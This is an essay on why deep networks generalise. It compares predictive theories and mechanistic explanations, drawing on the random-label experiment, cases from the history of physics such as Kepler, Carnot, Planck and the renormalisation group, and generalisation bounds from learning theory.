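# Prediction and explanation in theories of why deep networks generalise

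## What has to be explained, and what it means to accept a theory

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that passes its input through many layers of simple operations. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, engineers run examples with known answers through the network and change the weights a little at a time so that the outputs come closer to those answers. They already have the answers to the training examples, so they care about generalisation, which is the trained network's performance on new data from the same source.

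Deep networks generalise well on images, text and much else, often when they have enough weights to memorise every training example, which is a warning sign in traditional statistics. Researchers have no agreed explanation, but they have several theories that predict how well a network will perform, some with considerable accuracy. Other sciences have also had predictions that worked without a settled account of why. How much such predictions establish depends on what needs explaining and on what counts as an explanation.

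### A network with six weights

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their model multiplies each of six input numbers by a weight and adds the results. It has four training examples. One is the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) with the answer 1, another is (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) with the answer −1, and the other two follow the same pattern, with their unique features in the third and fourth places. Each example therefore has one feature that no other example has, and a last feature that always equals the answer. A fifth example, (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1) with the answer −1, is held out as the test.

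The usual training method, gradient descent, works out for each weight which direction of change would lower the error, averages this over the examples, and takes a small step that way, again and again. If all the weights start at zero, it ends at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.8). Every training answer then comes out exactly right, since 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and the training error is zero. On the test example the model outputs −0.8 where the correct answer is −1. With error measured as half the squared difference, the test error is 0.02. The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data, so here it is also 0.02. (A small gap does not guarantee a low test error. A classifier that is wrong half the time on old and new data alike has a gap of zero.)

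The model is overparameterised, meaning it has more weights than training examples, and infinitely many settings of the weights fit the four examples perfectly. The setting (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) gives the shared feature no weight and fits each example through its private mark. The model has then memorised the examples, and on the test example it outputs 0, an error of 0.5. The setting (1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 0) fits just as well and outputs −5. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where rival hypotheses fit the same evidence equally well. The training data cannot explain why the model ended up at one of the good settings, because the bad settings also fit the data.

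### The random-label experiment

For a long time, the standard explanation of good generalisation relied on capacity, the range of labellings that a class of functions can fit. If a class is too rigid to fit arbitrary labels, but one of its functions fits 50,000 real ones, the fit is unlikely to be luck, and the function will probably do about as well on fresh data. A good fit doesn't provide this assurance if the class can fit any labelling.

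Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether deep networks are rigid in this sense. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes (cats, ships, trucks and so on), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. After training several networks on it in the ordinary way, they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again with the same method and settings. Training hardly slowed down, even though the random labels bore no relation to the images and so left no pattern to learn. The table gives accuracies in per cent for runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (altered copies of the training images).

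| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

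The Inception network, a design for image recognition, had a gap between training and test accuracy of about 14 percentage points on the true labels and about 90 on the random ones, where its test accuracy was no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels. The networks also fitted the CIFAR-10 training set when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with noise.

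The network, its size and the training method were the same in both runs; only the labels changed. Anything that was the same in both runs, including the network's capacity, cannot explain why one gap was 14 points and the other 90. Training reached memorising solutions when the labels were random, so we cannot argue that the network's effective capacity is small because training reaches only a few of the many functions it could represent. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is the average success of the best function in a class at matching random labels. The experiment comes close to measuring it directly, and the result is near the maximum, where the guarantees built on it become trivial.

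The usual methods of preventing overfitting do not explain why these networks generalise either. The Inception network scored 89.05 per cent on CIFAR-10 with both augmentation and weight decay, and 85.75 per cent without them. On ImageNet, removing them lowered accuracy by 18 points, to 59.8 per cent, but random guessing would score only 0.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say that all their models generalise very well without regularisation, which overstates the performance of the two perceptrons, as they were right only about half the time. One of these perceptrons has the most weights of the four networks, yet it also has one of the largest gaps between training and test accuracy. Since all four networks can memorise their training data, something about the design must matter that the number of weights does not capture.

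The experiment does not refute the theorems about capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the classical theory gives a guarantee for every possible source of data, provided capacity is limited. When capacity is not limited, the guarantee no longer applies, but a method may still succeed on the data it actually meets. The experiment does rule out the explanation that a network generalises because it could not have memorised its training data.

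Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks even this overstates the puzzle. He obtains the same behaviour from a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that can fit random labels and still generalise on real ones, and concludes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". On his account, a learner can generalise however large its capacity, provided it favours simpler solutions among those that fit. He seems right that the phenomenon is not special to deep networks; Chatterjee and Zielinski make the same point with decision trees, which grow larger on random data. But a theory still has to explain where the preference for simpler solutions comes from and why it suits the data.

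### Three questions in one

"Why do networks generalise?" is really three questions, and the six-weight model is simple enough to answer each of them separately.

Training the model led to this setting of the weights, out of all those that fit, because every example pushes the last weight in the same direction, while each private weight is pushed by only one example. Averaged over the four examples, the push on the last weight is four times as strong as the push on each private weight, so the last weight grows most. This account describes a training mechanism, the process by which training selects one network from those that fit the data. A training method's tendency to favour some solutions over others is its inductive bias. For linear models like this one, Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent from zero arrives at the fitting solution with the smallest norm, or overall size of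 the weights. The sum of the squared weights is 0.8 for the solution it finds and 4 for the memorising one.

Another question is what the resulting network computes. In this example, it multiplies the shared feature by a weight of 0.8 and adds a small correction for each private mark. This is easy to see in a network of six numbers, but working it out for 1.6 million is a research problem. The solution would describe a learned mechanism, the computation that the trained network carries out. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, warn against expecting an answer to one question to answer the other. An account of why networks in general do well on images may rely on statistical features with no human-readable meaning, and may not show why a particular network labelled a particular picture "dog".

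The last thing to explain is why that computation works on new data. In the toy world it works because the shared feature has the same relation to the answer in the test example as it did in training. If the data had come from a different source, and the answer to the test example were 1, gradient descent would have produced the same weights and the same output of −0.8. The error would then have been 1.62, which is worse than the memorising solution's 0.5. Whether the same preference helps or hurts therefore depends on the source of the data.

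Batterman and Woodward suggest that the low-norm functions favoured by gradient descent suit photographs because brightness tends to change slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge, at every scale. They say that gradient descent's preference for these functions does not by itself explain why the functions generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues extend this criticism to those who call the preference "simplicity" and invoke Occam's razor. Classical theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a whole class of functions to generalisation, but as far as they know, nobody has a comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function, which also varies with the language used to describe it. A result in Zhang and colleagues supports their criticism. On handwritten digits, reprocessing the images raised the norm of the smallest solution from about 220 to 390, yet the test error halved,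 from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

### Flagpoles and barometers

A theory could forecast test error accurately without answering any of these questions. Whether such a theory explains anything depends on what an explanation is. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, starts from the modest definition that an explanation answers a why-question, and lists the good generalisation of deep networks among the phenomena not yet explained.

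In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave a much stricter account, which became known as the covering-law account. They held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and a statement of the particular circumstances. This makes explanation and prediction the same operation. An astronomer who deduces next year's eclipse from the laws of motion predicts it, and after the eclipse the same deduction explains it. If this account were right, a theory that correctly derived the test error of networks from general laws would have explained that error.

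Two counterexamples did the most to undermine the view that deducing a fact from regularities and other facts is enough to explain it. In the first, a flagpole ten metres high casts a shadow ten metres long when the sun is at 45 degrees. One can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction seems to explain the length. One can deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length equally well, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high. In the second, a sharp fall in a barometer's reading regularly comes before a storm, so one can predict the storm from the reading and this regularity. They do not explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both the storm and the fall in the reading.

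Many quantities that track generalisation might predict it without causing it. If networks with small norms reliably had low test errors, the small norm might be the cause, or easy data might be keeping both the norm and the error low. The correlation alone would not distinguish these possibilities. Proof does not remove the difficulty either. *PAC-Bayes* is a family of proved guarantees about error on new data, and *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) concludes that they show that generalisation occurs but give little insight into it. Cognitive scientists have a similar dispute over networks that predict activity in the visual areas of the brain. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* considers whether predicting this activity explains how those areas work.

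### Mechanisms and interventions

The flagpole and barometer deductions leave out what produces what. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave one account of this connection in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to an end condition. Their main examples come from biology, such as how one nerve cell signals the next by releasing chemicals. On their account, explaining this signalling means showing which parts do what, and in what order.

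James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed if something else had been different. We test an explanation by intervening, which means changing the supposed cause without changing anything else that could affect the outcome by another route. Holding the barometer's needle still does not stop the storm. Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow by lowering the lamp leaves the pole as it was. Combining the two accounts gives a usable definition of a mechanism as the parts and processes that produce a behaviour, such that changing them changes the behaviour in a known way.

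The random-label experiment refuted an explanation, and by this standard it also showed that the relation between images and labels is among the causes of good generalisation. Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels, and the generalisation gap grew from 14 points to 90. The experiment does not show which features of that relation matter.

Chatterjee and Zielinski change how the network is trained. If networks generalise because shared pushes outweigh private ones, then replacing the average push on each weight with the median should suppress memorisation, and in the six-weight model it does. Three of the four examples exert no push on any given private weight, so the median there is zero. Only the last weight grows, and the test output becomes exactly −1. If the shared feature is removed from the data, the median is zero for every weight and the model cannot memorise at all. They report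 that similar changes also reduce memorisation in real networks.

Räz says that idealised cases such as toy models show how a phenomenon could arise, but that it takes further work to show that it does arise that way in the networks people use. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, doubts that researchers can keep finding learned mechanisms by taking networks apart piece by piece as models grow more complex.

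### Accepting a theory without believing it

A theory of generalisation may predict well before anyone has confirmed its mechanism. Someone who doubts that it explains generalisation can still accept it, in the sense Bas van Fraassen defends in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He calls a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, including those nobody has yet observed. He argued that accepting a theory requires only believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it, by posing problems in its terms, designing experiments around it and relying on its forecasts. Believing the theory true also requires believing its claims about things no one can observe, and van Fraassen held that science never requires this. An engineer could similarly use a formula for test error to decide how large a network to build, while suspending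 judgement on the formula's account of training.

Realists, who hold that we often have good reason to take the extra step, reply that acceptance of this kind leaves success unexplained. If there were nothing like electrons, it would be a miracle that theories of electrons get so much right, and the best explanation of their success is that they are at least approximately true. This is the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam put in its best-known form in the 1970s. Van Fraassen answered with natural selection: science discards theories that fail, so it is no wonder that the survivors succeed. The answer seems to me incomplete

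Selection explains why successful theories in general survive, but not why any one of them succeeds, especially on results that played no part in selecting it. This is why realists have emphasized novel predictions, though other philosophers dispute that such predictions deserve special weight.

Van Fraassen held that accepting a theory requires believing only what it says about things human beings can observe, a limit that is awkward to apply to neural networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that researchers can record every weight and every step of training, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than a lack of access. Withholding belief about hidden causes was reasonable for atoms when no one could inspect them, but it needs a different defence when researchers have the causes on file.

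There are therefore four questions to ask about a theory of generalisation, and a good answer to one does not replace an answer to the others. Does it predict a number, a ranking of networks, or only an upper bound on the error? How did researchers test it, and did they already have the results when they built it? What mechanism does it claim, in training or in the trained network, and has anyone intervened on that mechanism? On which networks and data does it fail, and do those failures count against the claimed mechanism or only against the accuracy of the predictions?

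## How physics came to accept predictions before mechanisms

Physicists have relied on several theories for decades without knowing what produced the regularities they described. In some cases they found the mechanism later. In others they discarded a mechanism and kept the predictions. They still disagree about what mechanism, if any, underlies quantum mechanics. Astronomers also trusted a formula that had two celebrated successes and then failed badly, so a few good predictions were not enough to make a theory reliable.

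### Kepler's laws and Newton's missing cause

Johannes Kepler published three laws of planetary motion between 1609 and 1619. Each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet speeds up as it gets closer to the Sun. The square of a planet's period (the time it takes to go round the Sun) is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. If we measure distance in multiples of the Earth–Sun distance and time in years, the square equals the cube. Jupiter's distance is 5.2, so its period should be the square root of 5.2³, or about 11.9 years, which matches the observed period.

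Kepler's tables also implied that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631. Pierre Gassendi watched the crossing from Paris, a year after Kepler's death. Kepler thought the rotating Sun pushed the planets around their orbits with a force like magnetism. His predictions did not depend on this idea, and astronomers later dropped it.

Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) derived a law of force from these regularities. The derivation is short for a circular orbit. A body circling at distance r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². If T² is proportional to r³, the acceleration is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r². The Sun's pull therefore falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Newton used the same law for falling bodies, the Moon, the tides and comets, but he could not explain how the Sun could pull on a planet across empty space.

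The followers of Descartes did have a mechanism, which they held to be a vortex of invisible matter that carried the planets round the Sun. Newton replied in the *General Scholium*, an essay he added to the second edition of the *Principia* in 1713, that no vortex could obey two of Kepler's laws at once. Under the second law, a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the speed of the vortex would have to be inversely proportional to distance from the Sun, and matter at distance r would take a time proportional to r² to go round. Under the third law, which compares the orbits of different planets, that time would have to be proportional to r^1.5.

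In the same essay Newton admitted that he had not discovered the cause of gravity, and he declined to invent one. He still held that gravity really exists and acts as his laws describe, so he did not treat it as a mere calculating device. In a rule included in the third edition, he wrote that we should take what we infer from phenomena as true, or very nearly true, despite any rival hypotheses people imagine, until new phenomena correct it or reveal exceptions.

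By the 1840s Uranus was departing from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated that planet's position. Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position on 23 September 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed from prediction, turning by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than the known planets could account for. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but none existed. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the difference in 1915, and it replaced Newton's force with the curvature of space and time. Newton's theory now counts as a close approximation in limited circumstances, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*.

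### A rule that worked twice

Neptune was a triumph for Newton's theory, but it did not fit another rule that astronomers had come to trust. Johann Titius proposed the rule in 1766, and Johann Bode made it famous a few years later. In modern notation, it gives a planet's distance from the Sun as a = 0.4 + 0.3·2ⁿ, where the Earth's distance is 1. Venus has n = 0, the Earth 1, Mars 2, Jupiter 4 and Saturn 5. No whole number gives Mercury's distance of about 0.4, so for Mercury one drops the second term.

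Titius's rule fitted the distances of the six known planets well, but he already knew those distances when he proposed it, so the real tests were the later discoveries.

| Body | Discovered | n | Distance by the rule | Measured distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 1781 | 6 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 64 = 19.6 | 19.2 | 2% |
| Ceres | 1801 | 3 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.8 | 2.77 | 1% |
| Neptune | 1846 | 7 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 128 = 38.8 | 30.1 | 29% |

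The rule predicted the distances of Uranus and Ceres before either was discovered, so these successes deserve some weight, though less than astronomers gave them. If a planet beyond Saturn could equally well have been anywhere from 12 to 30 astronomical units from the Sun, it had about a 4 per cent chance of falling within 0.4 units of the rule's value, as Uranus did. Ceres was a weaker test because it belongs to a wide belt of small bodies, many of which orbit near the predicted 2.8 units.

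These successes justified searching the gap between Mars and Jupiter, which took a few nights at the telescope, but not treating the rule as a law of nature or trusting it one doubling further out. Le Verrier started from the rule's distance and ended with a planet about 36 units away. He still got the direction right, because over a few decades a heavier, more distant planet pulls on Uranus in nearly the same way as a lighter, nearer one. Pluto, which Clyde Tombaugh found in 1930, averages 39.5 units from the Sun, so one could save the rule by skipping Neptune, but a rule that lets us skip planets rules out very little.

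The weakness of the Titius–Bode rule was the narrow range of its tests, not its lack of a mechanism, since Newton had no mechanism for gravity either. Kepler's relation between period and distance also holds for the moons of Jupiter and Saturn, which he had not used to find it. Newton's law applies to both the height of tides and the paths of comets. The Titius–Bode rule gave only the planets' distances from the Sun, and because six planets had been used to construct it, few were left to test it on.

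### Heat without atoms

Simon and colleagues cite the steam engine as a technology that came before its theory. Engineers had been building steam engines for over a century when Sadi Carnot asked, in 1824, how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat. He considered an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to move heat from cold to hot. If another engine got more work from the same heat between the same two temperatures, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse, return all the heat to the boiler and still have work left over. The two engines together could then produce work forever from nothing. Carnot took this to be impossible, and concluded that no engine can do better than the ideal one and that the limit depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam, air or another substance.

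In its modern form the limit is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with a boiler at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300 can turn at most a third of the heat into work.

Carnot wrongly believed that heat was an indestructible fluid, which drives an engine by falling from hot to cold as water drives a mill. In fact, part of the heat becomes work. Yet in 1849, while the fluid theory was still respectable, James Thomson used Carnot's reasoning to predict that pressure lowers the freezing point of water. His brother William, later Lord Kelvin, soon measured the effect and found it was about the size predicted. When Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rebuilt the theory around 1850, they kept Carnot's limit but based it instead on the principle that heat does not pass from cold to hot unaided. The success of James Thomson's novel prediction had therefore not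 confirmed that heat was an indestructible fluid.

In 1822, Joseph Fourier published an equation for the flow of heat along a bar, ∂T/∂t = D ∂²T/∂x², where T is the temperature at position x and time t, and D depends on the material. Under this equation, a point warms up if it is cooler than the average of its immediate neighbours, and it warms faster when the difference is bigger. Fourier wrote that the primary causes are unknown to us, and his equation works equally well whether heat is a fluid or a motion of particles.

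Scientists also disputed whether the particles existed. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann derived the behaviour of gases from collisions between molecules, but late in the nineteenth century Ernst Mach and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction. In 1905 Einstein showed how to test whether atoms exist. If molecules constantly strike a tiny grain floating in water, the grain should wander at random, and its average squared displacement should grow in proportion to time, so that it typically gets twice as far in four minutes as in one. Physicists could also use the size of the displacement to calculate how many molecules a given amount of matter contains.

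Jean Perrin measured this from 1908 by following grains of resin under a microscope. He also counted how the grains thin out with height, as air does up a mountain. The two methods gave between about 6 and 7 × 10²³ molecules in a mole, the standard amount used in chemistry, and Perrin collected other phenomena, from the blue of the sky to radioactivity, that gave similar values. Ostwald accepted atoms in 1909. From the mechanism, physicists also learned a limit of the older theory, thermodynamics. Its laws describe averages over enormous numbers of molecules, and small systems depart from those averages. This is why a grain keeps jiggling in water of uniform temperature, which strict thermodynamics does not allow for.

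### Planck's formula and the quantum

A hot furnace glows with light of many frequencies, and by the 1890s physicists could measure how much energy it gives off at each. Wilhelm Wien's formula of 1896 fitted the high frequencies, but new measurements in 1900 showed that it failed at the low ones. In October of that year Max Planck found a formula that fitted everything. It gives the energy density u at frequency ν and temperature T:

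u = (8πν²/c³) × hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1)

Here c is the speed of light, and k and h are constants. The first factor counts the ways light of that frequency can vibrate inside the furnace, and the second gives the average energy of each. When hν is small compared with kT, the second factor is close to kT, the value that classical physics assigned to every frequency. Using kT for every frequency would put unlimited energy at high frequencies. In Planck's formula, the average energy instead falls off exponentially at high frequencies, as Wien had found.

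Planck had found his formula by joining two known limits, and he spent the next weeks looking for a reason for it. In December he derived it by supposing that the vibrating charges in the furnace walls hold energy only in whole multiples of hν. He did not know whether this was a fact about nature or a step in the calculation. The formula still held well beyond the data it had come from. Its constants gave about 6.2 × 10²³ molecules per mole, years before Perrin's experiments with grains.

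Einstein proposed in 1905 that light itself comes in portions of energy hν. If so, the energy of the electrons that light knocks out of a metal should rise linearly with the light's frequency, with a slope of h. Robert Millikan spent about ten years testing this prediction and confirmed it in 1916, but he called Einstein's hypothesis reckless. He accepted the equation without accepting the mechanism, which in this case physicists later adopted.

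Quantum mechanics, which Werner Heisenberg, Erwin Schrödinger and others built in 1925 and 1926, left more unexplained. Its central equation describes how a wave spreads, and Max Born's rule turns the square of the wave's height at a place into the probability of finding the particle there. Nobody has established what happens between the wave spreading and the particle being found. In David Bohm's version, the particle always has a definite position and the wave guides it. In Hugh Everett's, every possible outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the world. Both are built to yield the same probabilities as the textbook theory, which makes this a clear case of underdetermination.

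Experiments can still exclude some mechanisms. In 1964 John Bell considered two separated particles whose measurement results are all fixed in advance and which cannot influence each other at a distance. He proved that the correlations between their results must stay within a limit that quantum mechanics sometimes breaks. John Clauser and three colleagues published a version of the limit in 1969, in which a certain combination of correlations cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics allows it to reach about 2.83, and experimenters have repeatedly found values above 2. The theory's extension to electromagnetism correctly predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion. Physicists who disagree about the wave function use the same equations to design lasers.

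### Why different materials behave alike

In all these cases, a lower-level account of what produces the behaviour was missing. Some philosophers think that more lower-level detail would not help with another class of phenomena.

In a closed kettle below 647 kelvin, liquid water and vapour can exist side by side with different densities. As the temperature rises towards this critical temperature, the difference in density shrinks to zero. Carbon dioxide does the same at 304 kelvin. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, notes that near the critical temperature the density difference is proportional to ε^β, where ε is the fractional distance from that temperature, and that β is the same for fluids made of quite different molecules. He cites a 1945 plot on which rescaled data for eight fluids lie on one curve. When certain magnets are heated, their magnetisation vanishes with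 the same exponent.

In data from 1971, β was 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, and 0.315 for a simple model of a three-dimensional magnet. Later work brought both close to 0.33. Physicists call this agreement between unlike systems universality. With β at 0.33, the density difference in a fluid shrinks about 4.5 times when the fluid comes a hundred times closer to its critical temperature. For the same magnet model in two dimensions, β is 1/8 and the corresponding factor is only 1.8.

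The renormalisation group, which Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1960s and 1970s, explains it. It is a procedure for describing a system more and more coarsely. The Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Kadanoff's procedure divides the grid into blocks of, say, nine magnets and replaces each block with one magnet that points the way the majority did. It then shrinks the new grid to the old spacing, calculates how strongly the new magnets must influence one another, and repeats these steps on the new grid.

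This can be worked out by hand for a single row of magnets by keeping every second magnet instead of taking majorities. Let t measure how strongly neighbours agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Each step squares t. A row that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.81, then 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19, and a row that starts at 0.5 also approaches 0. Only 0 and 1 stay the same, so they are called fixed points. Rows that start with different values of t below 1 therefore become indistinguishable at large enough scales.

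In two or three dimensions there is a further fixed point, and systems exactly at their critical temperature move towards it. At that temperature there are patches of aligned magnets of every size, with smaller patches inside larger ones, so the coarsening can continue indefinitely. As it continues, most differences between materials fade. Systems that reach the same fixed point form a universality class, and how nearly critical systems move away from that point determines β. The calculation also shows which features survive the coarsening, namely the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes at the critical point.

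### Whether an explanation needs causes

Batterman holds that this demonstration is an explanation, and that the molecular details could not provide one. If we had a computer big enough to calculate β for water from its molecules and for xenon from its atoms, we would have two correct derivations and still not know why the answers agree. To explain the agreement, we have to show that β does not depend on the ways water and xenon differ, and why it depends on dimension and symmetry.

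Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, use the same idea to explain why highly simplified models work. Particles hopping on a hexagonal grid look nothing like a real liquid, yet their average motion reproduces how a liquid flows through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls. They argue that we can use the model to understand the liquid because the renormalisation group places both in the same universality class.

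Marc Lange objects that this is less novel than it seems, because belonging to the same class is just another feature that the model and the liquid share. He also points out that the relation runs both ways, so if shared membership lets the model explain the liquid, it should also let the liquid explain the model. The flagpole example has the same problem. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that what needs explaining is the pattern across many systems, and that neither the model nor any one liquid explains the other. This answers the symmetry objection, but on this view the class alone does not explain why the water in a particular kettle behaves as it does.

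Others hold that explaining a physical event means citing its causes, and that nothing here shows otherwise. Alexander Reutlinger argued that the procedure cannot be causal because its steps are mathematical operations on descriptions, and one description does not happen before another. Sullivan, in *Universality Caused*, answers that the starting description represents interactions between particles, and each later one represents the same interactions more coarsely. An explanation that leaves out detail can still cite causes, as when we explain why a glass burst by citing the pressure of the gas inside, without following any molecule. Similarly, biologists explain why golden moles and marsupial moles, which are not closely related, have similar fur and claws by citing the similar habitats that shaped both, leaving out most of each animal's history.

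Sullivan seems right that an explanation can ignore detail and still cite causes. Dimension even passes Woodward's test of intervention, at least roughly, because β changes if a magnet is made as a very thin film instead of a solid block, but not if one suitable material is exchanged for another. But Batterman's main point does not depend on the explanation being non-causal. Data from eight fluids fall on a single curve, which is evidence that molecular details don't matter. The renormalisation group gives a reason why they don't, and also an idea of which other systems should fall on the curve.

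### When relying on predictions was reasonable

Newton had no instrument that could reveal what connects the Sun to a planet, and chemists in 1850 could not observe the effects of molecules on individual grains. Waiting for a mechanism would have meant giving up useful predictions for lack of evidence that no one could then obtain. This justifies accepting predictions without a mechanism only while that evidence remains out of reach. After Perrin's experiments, a shortage of evidence was no longer a reason to withhold belief in atoms.

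The stability of the laws also mattered. All electrons have the same charge, and gravity acts on Neptune as it acts on Uranus, so physicists could apply a formula found in one case to another they had never examined. The planets' distances from the Sun, by contrast, depend on how this one system happened to form, so even an accurate pattern in them gives little reason to expect the same pattern beyond the last known planet.

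Independent tests strengthened the case for a theory more than repeated ones did. The Brownian motion of grains in water and the radiation from a furnace seem unrelated, yet both give nearly the same value for the number of molecules in a mole. That would be an astonishing coincidence if molecules did not exist. Similarly, the discovery of Neptune added much more to the case for Newton's theory of gravity than another thousand measurements of Jupiter's position would have.

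Physicists also knew, at least roughly, where they could trust each theory. Simon and colleagues observe that every branch of physical science breaks down outside some range, and that students learn the limits along with the laws. Physicists usually discovered these limits late. In 1800 nobody could have said that Newton's law of gravity would go slightly wrong close to the Sun, but astronomers had a record of the distances, speeds and masses at which the law had held, and they took a risk whenever they applied it beyond them. An account of the mechanism sometimes let physicists predict a limit. The theory of molecules, for example, implied that the laws of heat must fail for very small things.

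## Bounds on test error that are proved but often predict little

Statistical learning theorists try to prove generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on a network's error on new data. Each bound holds with a stated probability, as long as the new data come from the same source as the training data. For most deep networks these bounds have been vacuous, meaning too loose to rule anything out. For example, one might guarantee only that the error rate is below 300 per cent. Researchers have since proved some bounds that are not vacuous, but it remains open whether these explain why a network generalises or only show that it does.

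### From one network to every network

Take a network that someone has fixed before looking at any data, and measure its error rate on n examples drawn independently from the source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages, limits the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by t or more. That chance is at most e^(−2nt²). If we accept a chance δ of being wrong, we can set this expression equal to δ and solve for t:

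t = √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

With 50,000 examples (the size of the CIFAR-10 training set) and δ = 0.05, t is 0.0055, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the true error is at most about half a percentage point above the measured error.

Training spoils this argument, because it chooses the network by looking at the examples. If someone tries a million networks on the same examples and keeps the best, its low error may be luck. We therefore need a guarantee that covers all the candidates at once. With N candidates, we allow each one a chance δ/N of breaking its guarantee, and the chance that any of them does so is then at most δ. The margin becomes

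t = √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/2n)

For a million candidates it is 0.013, a little over twice the margin for one.

The shares need not be equal. We can give network h the share P(h)δ, provided we fix the numbers P(h) before seeing the data and they sum to at most 1. Theorists call P a prior, although it need not represent anyone's beliefs. In the formula, ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln N, so a network with a larger share gets a tighter guarantee.

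File length supplies a convenient prior. Suppose we write each network as a string of bits under a prefix-free code, in which no network's string is the beginning of another's. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. If a network's string has K bits, we give it the prior 2^−K. In this small code the priors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1, and no prefix-free code has a larger total. Since ln(1/2^−K) equals K ln 2, every network satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

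test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n)

Wilson fully proves the version with a general prior and points out that such a bound is easy to evaluate. One trains a network by any method, measures its training error and counts the bits in the stored file.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 again, a description of 10,000 bits adds 0.26 to the training error. A network that fits its training data perfectly would then be wrong on at most 26 per cent of new images, compared with 90 per cent for guessing among ten classes. But ten million weights stored at 32 bits each take 320 million bits, and the added term is then about 47, or 4,700 per cent. Because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent, the bound is informative only if the network can be described in fewer than about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes), which is less than three bits per training image.

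This bound can distinguish the two halves of the random-label experiment, which a measure of capacity cannot do. There are 10^50,000 ways to label 50,000 images with ten classes, and it takes about 166,000 bits to give each labelling its own description. Most networks that have memorised random labels therefore need about that many bits or more, which puts the added term for them above 1. A network with the same architecture trained on the true labels may have a much shorter description.

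### A classifier on which uniform convergence fails

The guarantees that cover many networks are examples of uniform convergence, which means that with high probability the training error is close to the test error for every function in a class simultaneously. The random-label experiment showed that the class of all functions a deep network can represent is too large for such a guarantee. Theorists responded by restricting the class to functions that gradient descent tends to reach, such as those computed by networks whose weights stay close to their starting values.

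Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first checked how the resulting bounds change as the training set grows. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. The test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples. Two well-known bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, because training on more data moved the weights further from their starting values. With sixteen times as much data, the error would fall to about 30 per cent of its old value and the bounds would grow more than sixfold. Because these bounds can rise while the error falls, they are poor candidates for explaining it, although they behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

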